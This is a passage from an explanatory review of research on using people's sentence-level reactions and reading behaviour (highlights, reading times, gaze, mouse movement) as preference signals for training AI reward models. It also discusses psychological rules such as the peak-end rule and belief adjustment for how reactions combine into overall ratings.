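Overall choices are not very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between AI responses three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was 74% when they had first called their preferred response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Reactions to parts of a response therefore don't have to be perfectly repeatable to be as reliable as the labels developers already use.

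Annotators took 455 seconds per pair to mark the responses and choose one, 9% longer than the 419 seconds it took to choose without marking. CH-Wang and colleagues think the difference is small because the annotators already had to read two long responses and form an opinion of them.

### What the marks contributed to training

CH-Wang and colleagues then used the marks to train the same model. They gave it one of its responses with an annotator's marks and reasons, and told it to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. A response with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions. They treated each version as better than the one before it, which gave them 1,303 training pairs.

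The researchers compared this kind of training with several others. Four people judged the results in 263 comparisons on 40 questions kept out of training.

| What the model learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Copying the finished rewrites | 1377 |
| Annotators' choices between two responses | 1465 |
| Original response against one with the first complaint fixed | 1525 |
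| Original response against the finished rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version against the one before it, with fewer pairs | 1620 |
| Each version against the one before it, all pairs | 1634 |

With human judges, the best method beat training on ordinary choices by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. The size of that gain is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or about 51% to 81% of comparisons. With an automated judge, which made many more comparisons, the gap was 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

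The extra pairs explain little of this gain. With the number of pairs cut to match the other methods, the rating fell only from 1634 to 1620. Most of the gain came with the switch from ordinary choices to finished rewrites, which changed several things at once. The rewriting model was given the passages the annotator disliked and the reasons. It also wrote a new response, whereas an ordinary comparison offers only two existing ones, which may both be poor. It was also instructed to correct formatting errors, whether or not anyone had marked them.

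To isolate what the marks contribute, the researchers would need to train on rewrites the model made without any marks. They could also move the marks to random passages, or keep the marks and remove the reasons. If unmarked rewrites produced the same gain, the human reactions would have added nothing. CH-Wang and colleagues ask whether annotators could skip the reasons or mark only one or two passages, and they hadn't yet tried having the model supply the feedback.

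The results therefore support using marks in training, at least for a small model, but they don't establish that a mark is good evidence of a fault. Each chain of rewrites follows one annotator's complaints, so the method can work even when annotators complain about different things.

### Whether a mark is a momentary reaction

Annotators could read a whole response before marking any of it. CH-Wang and colleagues told them to read carefully and to choose passages as if pointing them out to another person, and let them reopen and edit their marks. A mark may therefore be a considered judgement of one passage, made with the rest of the response in mind. Such a mark is closer to a post-hoc rating than to a momentary reaction, though it still shows which passage the annotator was judging.

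Media psychologists distinguish between recording people's reactions during exposure and asking them to recall those reactions afterward. In *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, Winkler and Appel list continuous responses separately from "self-probed emotional retrospections", in which people look back on what they felt.

An earlier study of fiction, *An Analysis of Reader Engagement in Literary Fiction through Eye Tracking* (Neis, Kim and colleagues, 2023), collected reactions retrospectively. People read two Chekhov stories and only then highlighted where they had felt curious, confused or connected to a character. Sentence features such as length and emotional content explained 3.7% of the variation in highlighting. The figure rose to 23% when the researchers allowed for differences between readers. The study found no relation between the highlights and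 how long readers had looked at a sentence. Readers marked few passages, so it could easily have missed a link, but it gives no reason to assume that later highlights match readers' reactions during reading.

Some methods ask raters to consider their marks when giving a final rating. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), an earlier method for judging machine translation, evaluators highlight the errors and then score the translation with those errors in mind. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly told annotators to think about their marks before choosing a response. The instructions therefore partly cause the marks and the final verdict to agree, so the two aren't independent pieces of evidence.

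Researchers could record when the rater makes each mark to find out how momentary the marks are. A mark made on the second sentence before the fifth appears can't depend on the fifth. If raters mark differently when they can see the whole response, the difference would show how much hindsight affects the marks.

### Whether reporting reactions changes the final rating

In the psychology paper *On the Making of an Experience*, 54 students listened to annoying sounds that had the same length and total intensity but grew louder or softer in different orders. Half of the students, chosen at random, only rated each sound afterwards, from 0 to 100. The other half also moved a marker on the screen while listening to show how annoyed they were.

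Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, found that reporting made the order matter less:

| | Sounds that ended by getting louder | Sounds that ended by getting softer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated only afterwards | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| Also reported annoyance throughout | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |

Reporting reactions during the experience shrank the difference in ratings between the patterns by a third, while the average rating hardly changed. In a second experiment, 120 students watched the value of an imaginary share portfolio rise and fall, and reporting again weakened the effect of the pattern. An earlier experiment on pain, in Ariely's *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998), had a similar result.

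Ariely and Zauberman suggest that people who report as they go divide the experience into parts, then rely more on the parts' average than on their order. Inserting silent gaps between the sounds had a similar effect, which supports this explanation. Scoring every sentence might affect raters in the same way. Suppose people who read the two bread answers without scoring each sentence rate them 50 and 70 out of 100, although the answers contain the same sentences. If scoring each sentence had as large an effect as reporting did with the sounds, the ratings would move to about 53 and 67.

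Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about whether reporting enjoyment while watching changes overall ratings. They showed 50 people 30-second clips of landscapes and dance. Half turned a dial to report their enjoyment during each clip, and half just watched. The groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.064), although with 25 people per group the study could have missed a small effect.

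After a break, everyone watched the clips again and used the dial. Agreement on the overall ratings fell among people who used it both times, from 0.43 to 0.31 for dance and from 0.44 to 0.39 for landscapes, but not among those who used it only the second time. Isik and Vessel still found no compelling evidence that reporting had altered the experience.

These results are compatible with those of Ariely and Zauberman, who also found no change in the average rating. Ariely and Zauberman's effect appears only when researchers compare experiences with the same content in different orders, and Isik and Vessel didn't rearrange their clips. Sentence-by-sentence scoring could therefore have an effect even if it leaves average ratings unchanged.

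Findings about sounds, share prices and videos may not apply to chatbot answers. A direct test would randomly assign raters either to score each sentence as they read or just to read, then have both groups rate whole answers that contain the same sentences in different orders. CH-Wang and colleagues compared how long annotators took with and without marking, but that comparison doesn't show whether marking changed their choices. Until someone runs a direct test, it would be safer to collect final ratings from people who haven't reported their reactions. If reporting reactions weakens the effect of order, some evaluators may prefer the altered ratings, but they should know that ordinary readers would have answered differently.

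### Agreement on parts and on wholes

Raters might agree more about a sentence than about a long answer, because they have less to weigh up. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third each from doctors, GPT-4 and a large Llama model. Three physicians judged each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others one highlighted sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer.

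The physicians could see the whole answer even when they rated one sentence, so their scores are considered judgements of parts rather than momentary reactions. The scores still show how agreement changes when raters judge smaller pieces. The physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated sentences (about 0.9) than when they rated whole answers (0.74), but much less about relevance (about 0.3 against 0.71). Their agreement about risks was poor in both cases.

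Bologna and colleagues attribute this to where the evidence is found. A physician can check a dose within one sentence, but whether that sentence is relevant may depend on the rest of the answer. The problem of omissions also arises here, because a missing warning isn't in any sentence.

The advantage for correctness may be smaller than it looks. The researchers used a version of kappa that assumes the same level of chance agreement however lopsided the ratings are. On a yes-or-no question, two raters who each approved 97% of answers at random would get a kappa of 0.88. When the physicians rated single sentences, all three sources scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for correctness. The physicians may have agreed so well partly because they saw few errors to disagree about.

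Comparisons between parts and wholes come out differently in different studies:

| What people judged | Agreement on parts | Agreement on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of medical answers (Bologna and colleagues) | 0.88–0.90 | 0.74 |
| Relevance of medical answers (Bologna and colleagues) | 0.29–0.32 | 0.71 |
| Preferences about AI responses (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Negligible | 0.47 |
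| Enjoyment of landscape clips, first viewing (Isik and Vessel) | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Enjoyment of dance clips, first viewing (Isik and Vessel) | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The studies used different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row. Raters agreed least about parts when they could choose which parts to mark, as one would expect. When all raters had to respond to the same material, they sometimes agreed more about the parts than about the whole.

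Physicians also gave the doctors' answers higher scores for correctness when they rated individual sentences (0.99) than when they rated whole answers (0.78). Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers marked the doctors down for being brief because they mistook length for information, and that rating one sentence at a time removed this bias. But raters of whole answers may also have noticed that something important was missing. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the answers against an independent list of what each patient needed to know.

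Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole. Rating three sentences gave nearly the same ranking as rating six, with a correlation above 0.8, so an evaluator can save much of that time by sampling. Sampling is riskier when one bad sentence can make an answer dangerous. If an answer has six sentences and one gives the wrong dose, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

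## Reading time, gaze and mouse movement as signs of preference

Asking raters to report their reactions takes time and may change their final ratings. A **reading trace** is behaviour recorded during reading, such as reading time, gaze or mouse movement, and requires no extra work from the rater. It could also be collected from people who never rate anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

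Reading time, gaze and mouse movement are harder to interpret than ratings because they have no agreed meaning. A rater who scores a sentence +2 has said that they liked it, but if they pause on it for four seconds, somebody has to work out why.

### What each trace records

Reading time is the simplest trace. It can cover a whole answer, a sentence or a single word.

An eye tracker gives more detail. The eyes move across a page in jumps, called saccades. Between jumps they rest on a word or two for a fraction of a second, which is called a fixation. A jump back to earlier text is called a regression. Researchers use these to calculate how long someone looked at each word, how often they returned to it and which words they never looked at.

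Researchers can mask or blur the text so that only the part under the mouse pointer is legible. The pointer's position then shows what the person is able to read. They can also record the pointer on an ordinary page, but there it may sit in a corner while the person reads something else.

All of these signals are ambiguous. Suppose a reader of the first bread answer pauses at "Too much salt slows yeast down, so weigh the salt." They may be trying to remember how much salt they used, which would mean the advice was useful. They may also doubt the claim, have lost track of the explanation or have been interrupted. A regression could mean that a sentence was worth rereading or that it made no sense the first time.

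Results also depend on what researchers use reading time, gaze or mouse movement to predict. If these signals predict the same rater's choice, they reflect that person's preference, which could rest on a pleasant tone. If they predict other people's choices, they still reflect preference, though not just one person's. To test directly whether the signals track quality, researchers need to predict an outcome such as a known defect or the result of an expert's fact-check.

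### Reading deliberately damaged texts

In an early study, *Reading Times Predict the Quality of Generated Text*, Zarrieß, Loth and Schlangen (2015) had 33 people read short German newspaper reports about robberies, some with known defects. A mask lifted from one sentence at a time. Twelve reports existed in three versions: the original, one in which a program had rearranged the words, and one in which the program had also chosen how to refer to the robber and the victim, which could leave it unclear who had done what. Four further reports contained severe errors that the researchers had inserted by hand. After each report, the participants rated its fluency and clarity.

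The researchers then tested how well ratings and reading measures could identify the version:

| What the model had to tell apart | Always guessing the commoner answer | Ratings | Reading measures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-damaged reports from all others | 75% | 76% | 97% | 96% |
| Reports with altered references from reordered and original ones | 67% | 68% | 94% | 95% |
| Reordered reports from originals | 50% | 66% | 67% | 75% |

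On these figures, reading measures were far better than ratings at detecting the worst texts. Participants took about as long to read reordered reports as originals, though, and Zarrieß and colleagues suggest that people may give up quickly on a text that is clearly defective. The models combined reading times and speeds for particular sentences.

The models received both the reading time and the speed, in words per second, for each sentence, and multiplying the two gives the sentence's word count. Replacing "the perpetrator" with "he" changes that count, and the hand-damaged reports were separate texts with their own lengths. The models may therefore have distinguished some versions partly by length, and not only by the participants' behaviour. Reordering a sentence doesn't change its length, and in that comparison the reading measures did about as well as the ratings.

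Even there, using both raised accuracy from 66% to 75%, so the reading measures may have added some predictive value. The gain is uncertain because the combined model used 17 predictors that the researchers had selected from a longer list. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that reading behaviour reflects quality, but less than the 97% would if taken alone.

### When slower reading goes with a better answer

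Chatbot answers rarely contain scrambled words, so they differ in subtler ways. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded the eye movements of 38 students, none of them native English speakers, as they read pairs of short AI answers in English. The students read the two answers one at a time, then saw both together and rated their preference on a five-point scale. The resulting dataset, GREAT, covers 39 texts averaging 65 words.

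The texts came from a public collection in which other people had already chosen between the answers. He and colleagues first used the students' eye movements to predict those choices. Three eye measures together explained 9.9% of the variation. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model, explained 6.2%, and all four measures explained 11.9%. On data not used for fitting, adding eye movements to surprisal raised the share of variation explained from 9.2% to 12.5%. The gain is modest, but the eye movements and the choices came from different people.

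In a second analysis, the researchers trained a small reward model to predict the students' own ratings. It picked the preferred answer 60.1% of the time with the text alone, and 63.9% of the time when the best pair of eye measures was added. These figures cover only strong preferences, which made up about 30% of the data.

The direction of the effects is harder to explain. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, also tracked people's eyes as they read AI answers one at a time, and their results differ from those of He and colleagues:

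| Measure | Higher values went with | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time per pixel of text | Preferred answers | He and colleagues |
| Number of regressions | Preferred answers | He and colleagues |
| Total fixation time | Rejected answers | He and colleagues |
| Looking time per word | Rejected answers | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues |

He and colleagues predicted that people would read better texts faster. People instead spent more time per pixel on better texts, although the paper counts this result as support for the prediction.

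The 24 readers in the study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues looked slightly longer at each word of the rejected answers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The "rejected" labels came with the original dataset, so this outcome too reflects other people's preferences rather than the readers' own. Preferred answers had longer words, which take longer to read, so word length can't explain why readers were slower on the rejected ones. But the preferred answers also contained more words, and people may skim long answers, which could explain the difference.

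Neither study supports a general rule that a long look means approval. A developer who wanted to use looking time would need ratings to find out whether longer looks indicate approval or disapproval for a particular kind of text and reader.

### Moving back and forth between two answers

When two answers are on the screen together, researchers can also track how a rater moves between them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset built from 1,000 pairs of AI responses, each judged by three of 300 online annotators. The prompt and both responses were blurred, and annotators moved the mouse over the words to read them. A section counted as re-read if an annotator left it and later came back for at least a second.

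Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. In 38.4% of cases they returned to the response they later chose, and in 25.4% to the one they rejected. Among those who re-read anything, 74% visited the chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues suggest was a final check before submitting. Annotators didn't re-read more often when the two responses were similar in meaning.

They also skipped text, mostly near the ends of responses. On average they skipped 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones, which suggests that many had made up their minds partway through. A rater who stopped reading the second bread answer after its two empty opening sentences would never reach the yeast test at the end. Their choice would look the same as that of a rater who had read everything, but the trace would show that they had stopped early.

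One trial shows how hard a single trace is to interpret. A user had asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one response said that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". An annotator lingered on this odd phrase but still chose the response containing it.

de Langis and colleagues compared these traces with agreement between annotators, which was low (0.25, where 0 is chance). Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. Going back and forth between the responses was more common among those who disagreed, and they also read about 7% more slowly. The share of words they read made no difference.

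A second look may be a sign of care, and repeated switching a sign of doubt. However, agreement among annotators doesn't show that a response is good, because three careful annotators can all prefer the same wrong answer. Making people uncover the text with a mouse may also alter the behavior being recorded. In a pilot survey, seven people complained that it slowed their reading.

### Traces of a decision already made

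If most people who re-read finish on the response they choose, the record of their reading may show the decision instead of the reactions that led to it. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) examined the timing in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* by tracking 30 people's eyes during 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images.

At first, people divided their gaze about equally between the images. About a second before they pressed the key, their gaze began to shift towards the one they would choose, and by the time they pressed it they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. The image they looked at last was enough to predict the choice with 76% accuracy, but the image they looked at first did not help predict it.

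Papadopoulos and colleagues then removed the last fixation from the model, and accuracy fell to 68%. They take this as evidence that a preference shows in people's gaze throughout the trial. But the model still included the total time spent on each image, which covers the final second. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% over the last second, that second alone can add as much as 0.3 seconds to the difference, so the final shift could account for all of it.

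A shift in gaze just before a choice may help form a preference as well as reflect it, since earlier research suggests that looking at something can influence preference. Either way, a recording that runs up to the moment of choice is poor evidence of what people thought while they were taking in the options. Researchers could discard the last few seconds and measure how much accuracy remains. He and colleagues avoided part of the problem by recording students' reading before the rating screen appeared, although a student could still have decided halfway through the second text.

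A different measure, how often people switched between the images, was related to their confidence. They switched 0.38 times a second when they had little confidence in their choice and 0.31 times when they had a lot. The number of switches distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". This fits the PreferRead result about going back and forth.

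When evaluators already have a rater's preference label, reading time, gaze and mouse movement may be more useful for detecting doubt than for predicting the choice, because the label doesn't show how sure the rater was. Developers could give uncertain choices less weight in training, but that might not improve the chatbot, since a confident rater can be wrong.

### Webcams and ordinary mouse movement

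Predicting choices is useful when people don't provide labels, which is the case Chang and colleagues had in mind. They tracked online workers' gaze with the workers' own webcams rather than laboratory equipment, and followed the mouse on an ordinary web page. Their dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 sessions from 59 workers. Each worker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and either rated one chatbot's answers or compared two. The website recorded which character of the text the worker was looking at and where the mouse was about ten times a second.

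The best model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker would prefer about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A model with the reading traces reached 64%. The most useful measures included how long workers spent on each answer and how far into it they got. Workers who liked an answer tended to finish it. Mouse data helped more than webcam data, especially for long answers, which workers had to scroll.

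There are two reasons to doubt the 64% figure. The first is how the researchers chose their measures. They tested the model by cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. This test is fair only if the held-out part plays no role in building the model. But the researchers started with over 100 measures and kept the 50 that worked best on all the data, including the parts they later used for testing. Some of the 50 may have been kept because they happened to fit those test cases. With every measure included, accuracy was 60.7%, which is about five points above the text-only models instead of nine.

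The rating questions were also on the same screen, below the answers, and the recording continued while workers responded to them. A worker might choose an answer, then look back at it and move the mouse towards the button. The researchers tried to exclude the time workers spent rating or typing, but they had to estimate when this was, and they also kept versions of the measures that included it. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from workers acting on a choice they had already made. Real use would have no rating questions, so that part of the signal would disappear.

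The outcome was always the choice of the same worker who produced the traces. The researchers had deliberately offered topics that people had heard of but didn't know well, so a worker's preference is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Traces were also much less informative about absolute scores, explaining only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers.

Chang and colleagues went on to use the predicted choices for training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so, without a separate reward model. They trained eight small models this way, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the responses from 1 to 10 before and after:

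| Source of the preferences used in training | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Predictions from traces, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Predictions from traces, without the webcam | 63% | 0.35 |
| Predictions from mouse and webcam | 64% | 0.19 |

Predictions based on mouse movement gave the largest gain, nearly three times that of the text-only predictions. Adding webcam data made the predictions slightly more accurate but the training less effective, so better prediction of choices can't be the whole reason for the gain. The webcam data was noisy, and the model may have learned some of the noise. The workers' actual choices also helped less than the mouse-based predictions of those choices. Chang and colleagues point out that their training method used the degree of confidence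 attached to each prediction, which the workers' choices lacked.

This is the closest the study comes to measuring quality, but the judge was another AI model. In a small check, human workers compared responses to 30 questions from one of the eight models before and after it was trained on predictions from mouse and webcam data together. They first searched the internet to check a claim in each response. They preferred the trained model's response overall in 37% of comparisons and the earlier version's in 15%, and found the trained model's responses more relevant. The improvement in factual accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers did not report a similar check for training on mouse data alone, which had done best with the AI judge.

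Mouse movement is also easy for a company to collect from every user. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to do so without consent.

A webcam can also record facial expressions. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) describes a program that drew sketches and used people's facial expressions to learn which ones they liked. In a pilot study, people's expressions were related to their ratings of the sketches, but varied a great deal between individuals. People also looked sadder and less concentrated the more sketches they had seen, so a developer who ignored this change could mistake tiredness for disappointment.

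### Gaze predicted from the text

Eye tracking is expensive, so some researchers predict gaze instead of recording it for each response. They train a model to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word, using eye-tracking recordings of people reading ordinary text. The model can then produce reading times for any AI response, including ones that no person has read.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added such predictions to reward models. On OASST1, a public set of conversations with human ratings, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% for one version of Llama 3. On Nvidia's HelpSteer2 it rose from 54.7% to 62.3%. The largest relative gains, over 40%, came on another test, RewardBench, but the original reward model had scored only 41% there, which is worse than guessing.

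In every case the outcome was other people's preference labels. More importantly, the input contained no observation of anyone reading the response. The predicted gaze is calculated from the text, so a perfect reward model that already had the text would learn nothing from it:

P(A preferred to B | texts, gaze predicted from texts) = P(A preferred to B | texts)

Real reward models are imperfect, so a feature calculated from the text can still help them. For example, a model that counts words badly may do better if given the word count. Predicted reading times may similarly indicate rare or difficult words, and they contain some information from the people whose reading data trained the predictor. But they can't show that a reader of this particular answer hesitated over a false claim.

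A more recent version tries to make the predicted gaze more like human vision. Someone reading English takes in three or four letters to the left of the point they are looking at, and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each predicted reading time over the neighbouring tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. A token at distance d receives a share in proportion to

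exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the reading time spreads and can differ between left and right. The reward model learned both values during training. With its average values of 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right, the next token to the left gets 46% of the weight of the central one, and the next to the right gets 96%.

With this change, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on the UltraFeedback dataset. The baseline was the earlier gaze-based reward model rather than a text-only one, so the gain shows the value of spreading the reading times, not of the reading times themselves.

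The resemblance to human vision also contributed little to accuracy. When Lee and colleagues made the spread equal on both sides, accuracy was still 74.2%, a gap of 0.6 points, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left, the reverse of the human pattern. Spreading the values may help mainly by smoothing out prediction errors, as the researchers suggest when they explain why their results varied less from run to run.

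When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues replaced the measured reading times of the 24 readers in the OASST-ETC data with predicted ones, the difference between preferred and rejected answers shrank by about 40%. For answers on which all the readers had agreed, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The predictor therefore missed part of the difference in how people read the two kinds of answer. Researchers could test whether the missing part is useful by giving the same reward model measured gaze in one condition and predicted gaze in the other, then comparing both sets of results with a fact-check of the answers.

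## How reactions combine into an overall rating

Recording scores, highlights or reading times produces a series of reactions, but the rater gives one overall rating of the response. Psychologists have proposed several rules for how people combine a series of reactions into one judgment. These rules make different predictions about the two bread answers, which contain the same six sentences in opposite order.

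### Three rules and two bread answers

The strong-opening answer starts with the yeast test and gets reactions of +2, +2, +1, 0, −1, −1. The strong-ending answer finishes with the yeast test and gets the same reactions in reverse order.

The simplest rule is a plain average. Both answers average 3 / 6 = 0.5, so the rater should like them equally.

According to the **peak-end rule**, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. The most intense reaction is the one furthest from zero, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and here it is +2 for both answers. If the peak and the end count equally, the ratings are:

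- Strong opening: (2 + (−1)) / 2 = 0.5
- Strong ending: (2 + 2) / 2 = 2

In 1992 the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn published the **belief-adjustment model**, in which people keep a running opinion and shift it with each new piece of evidence. One version of it is:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w(x_k − S_(k−1))

Here x_k is the reaction to sentence k, S_k is the running rating after that sentence, and w is the fraction of the gap between the running rating and the latest reaction that the rater closes. If the rater starts at 0 and w is always 0.4 (an invented figure), the rating after the first sentence of the strong-opening answer is 0 + 0.4(2 − 0) = 0.8. After the second sentence, it is 0.8 + 0.4(2 − 0.8) = 1.28.

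| Sentence | Strong opening: reaction | Running rating | Strong ending: reaction | Running rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.80 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | +2 | 1.28 | −1 | −0.64 |
| 3 | +1 | 1.17 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | +1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.02 | +2 | 0.90 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.39 | +2 | 1.34 |

The strong-ending answer scores 1.73 points higher. The last sentence makes up 40% of the final rating and the first only 3%, because each new sentence reduces the weight of the earlier ones. This extra weight on what came last is called **recency**, while extra weight on what came first is called **primacy**.

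The rater likes the third sentence of the strong-opening answer, about weighing salt, but it lowers the running rating because it is not as good as the two before it. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a related version of the model, in which mildly positive evidence can lower a belief if the evidence is below a minimum strength.

The plain average is a special case of the same formula. If the rater moves all the way to the first reaction, halfway to the second, a third of the way to the third and so on, the running rating always equals the average of the reactions so far. A rater who averages therefore becomes harder to move as the answer goes on, unlike a rater with a fixed w.

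### When the model predicts recency

In the bread calculation, the rater compares each sentence with their current opinion. Hogarth and Einhorn's model also covers people comparing evidence with a neutral point, as when they decide whether a claim is true. In this version, the stronger someone's current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) summarise this contrast effect for financial decisions in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

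Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that an answer is good. A favourable sentence closes 40% of the gap between the rater's current estimate and 100%, and an unfavourable one lowers the estimate by 40% of its current value. If the favourable sentence comes first, the estimate rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the unfavourable one comes first, the estimate falls to 30% and then rises to 58%, so in both orders the later sentence changes the estimate more.

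The order of two favourable sentences makes no difference. If one closes 40% of the gap and the other closes 20%, the belief ends at 76% either way. This version of the model therefore predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions and found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the items differed more in value, and it persisted after people were trained to help them understand the task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites more recent research in which people often put disproportionate weight on the latest outcome in a sequence.

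The formula in the bread calculation predicts an order effect even when every sentence is good. Reactions of +1 and then +2 give 1.04, while +2 and then +1 give 0.88. Researchers could test whether raters show this effect by reordering the sentences in answers that contain only good ones.

Hogarth and Einhorn also expected the result to depend on when people give their rating. For a short series of mixed evidence, they predicted:

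| Evidence | A new rating after every item | One rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex | Recency | Recency |

They reasoned that someone who rates simple evidence only at the end takes the first item as a starting point and makes one adjustment for the rest. Complex evidence is too much to hold in mind, so people update as they go even if nobody asks them to. They expected people to become less sensitive to new evidence over a long series, which would give earlier evidence more weight (a primacy effect).

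If raters find the bread sentences simple, the strong-opening answer could get the higher rating. Suppose a rater starts from their first reaction and moves 40% of the way to the average of the other five. The strong-opening answer gets 2 + 0.4(0.2 − 2) = 1.28, and the strong-ending answer gets −1 + 0.4(0.8 + 1) = −0.28. The same model can predict a higher rating for either answer, depending on how the evaluator collects the rating and how hard the text is.

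Ariely and Zauberman found that reporting annoyance at each moment during a series of sounds weakened the effect of the sounds' order. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions, which concern an updated opinion of everything so far. Asking raters "How good is this sentence?" might therefore weaken recency, while asking "How good is the answer so far?" might strengthen it.

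### Evidence for the peak-end rule

The research behind the peak-end rule began with unpleasant experiences. In an early study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone enduring something like loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. Across all the series, an equal weighting of the peak and the end explained 94% of the variation in judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

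The peak-end rule gives the shorter series a discomfort score of 8 and the longer one a score of 6, which matches people's judgements. But the plain average is also lower for the longer series, at 4.75 compared with 5. The comparison is evidence against the idea that people add up discomfort, because the longer series has the higher total, at 19 compared with 15. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the peak-end rule and averaging.

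Fredrickson and Kahneman then studied people's firsthand experiences. They showed short, plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, and made one version of each film three times as long as the other. Viewers reported their feelings throughout and rated the whole film afterwards. A weighted average of the peak and final reactions predicted these ratings well, and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

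Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. The procedure took between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients' discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted how they rated the procedure straight afterwards and a month later, but its length did not. The doctors and nurses rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's reports, and discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted their ratings too.

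The cold-water experiment, in which most students chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials, gives more direct evidence about endings. In both trials, the student held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the longer one, the hand stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The warming eased the discomfort of 21 students by at least 2 points on a 0-to-14 scale, and 17 of them chose to repeat the longer trial. It made little or no difference to the other 11, and only 5 of them chose the longer trial.

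Students' choices correlated strongly with which trial they remembered as more uncomfortable (0.80) and only weakly with how they compared the trials' lengths (0.16). On average they judged the difference in length correctly, so they seem to have ignored duration rather than forgotten it. In a repeat of the experiment without live reports, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so reporting discomfort during the trial did not cause this preference.

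Kahneman and colleagues thought that an improving or worsening trend could affect ratings too, not only the peak and the end, and they suspected that the opening moments sometimes dominate. They also noted that people may discount an earlier peak if it came from a hope that ended in disappointment. For example, a rater delighted by the promise of a quick fix for flat bread might give that delight no weight after finding that the response doesn't include the fix.

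A colonoscopy patient has only a memory of the procedure to judge, while someone rating a chatbot's answer usually still has the text on the screen. A rater who has forgotten the opening can reread it, as many of the annotators in the PreferRead study did. Spoken answers are closer to the original experiments.

### Why the plain average does as well

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022) and found a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations. The peak and end predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the trend or the amount of variation did. Duration had essentially no effect on evaluations.

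However, the plain average of all the moments predicted people's evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. This weakens the claim that memory distorts experience. Memory distorts experience only if people's ratings depart from a fair summary of what they felt, and the average is an obvious candidate for that summary.

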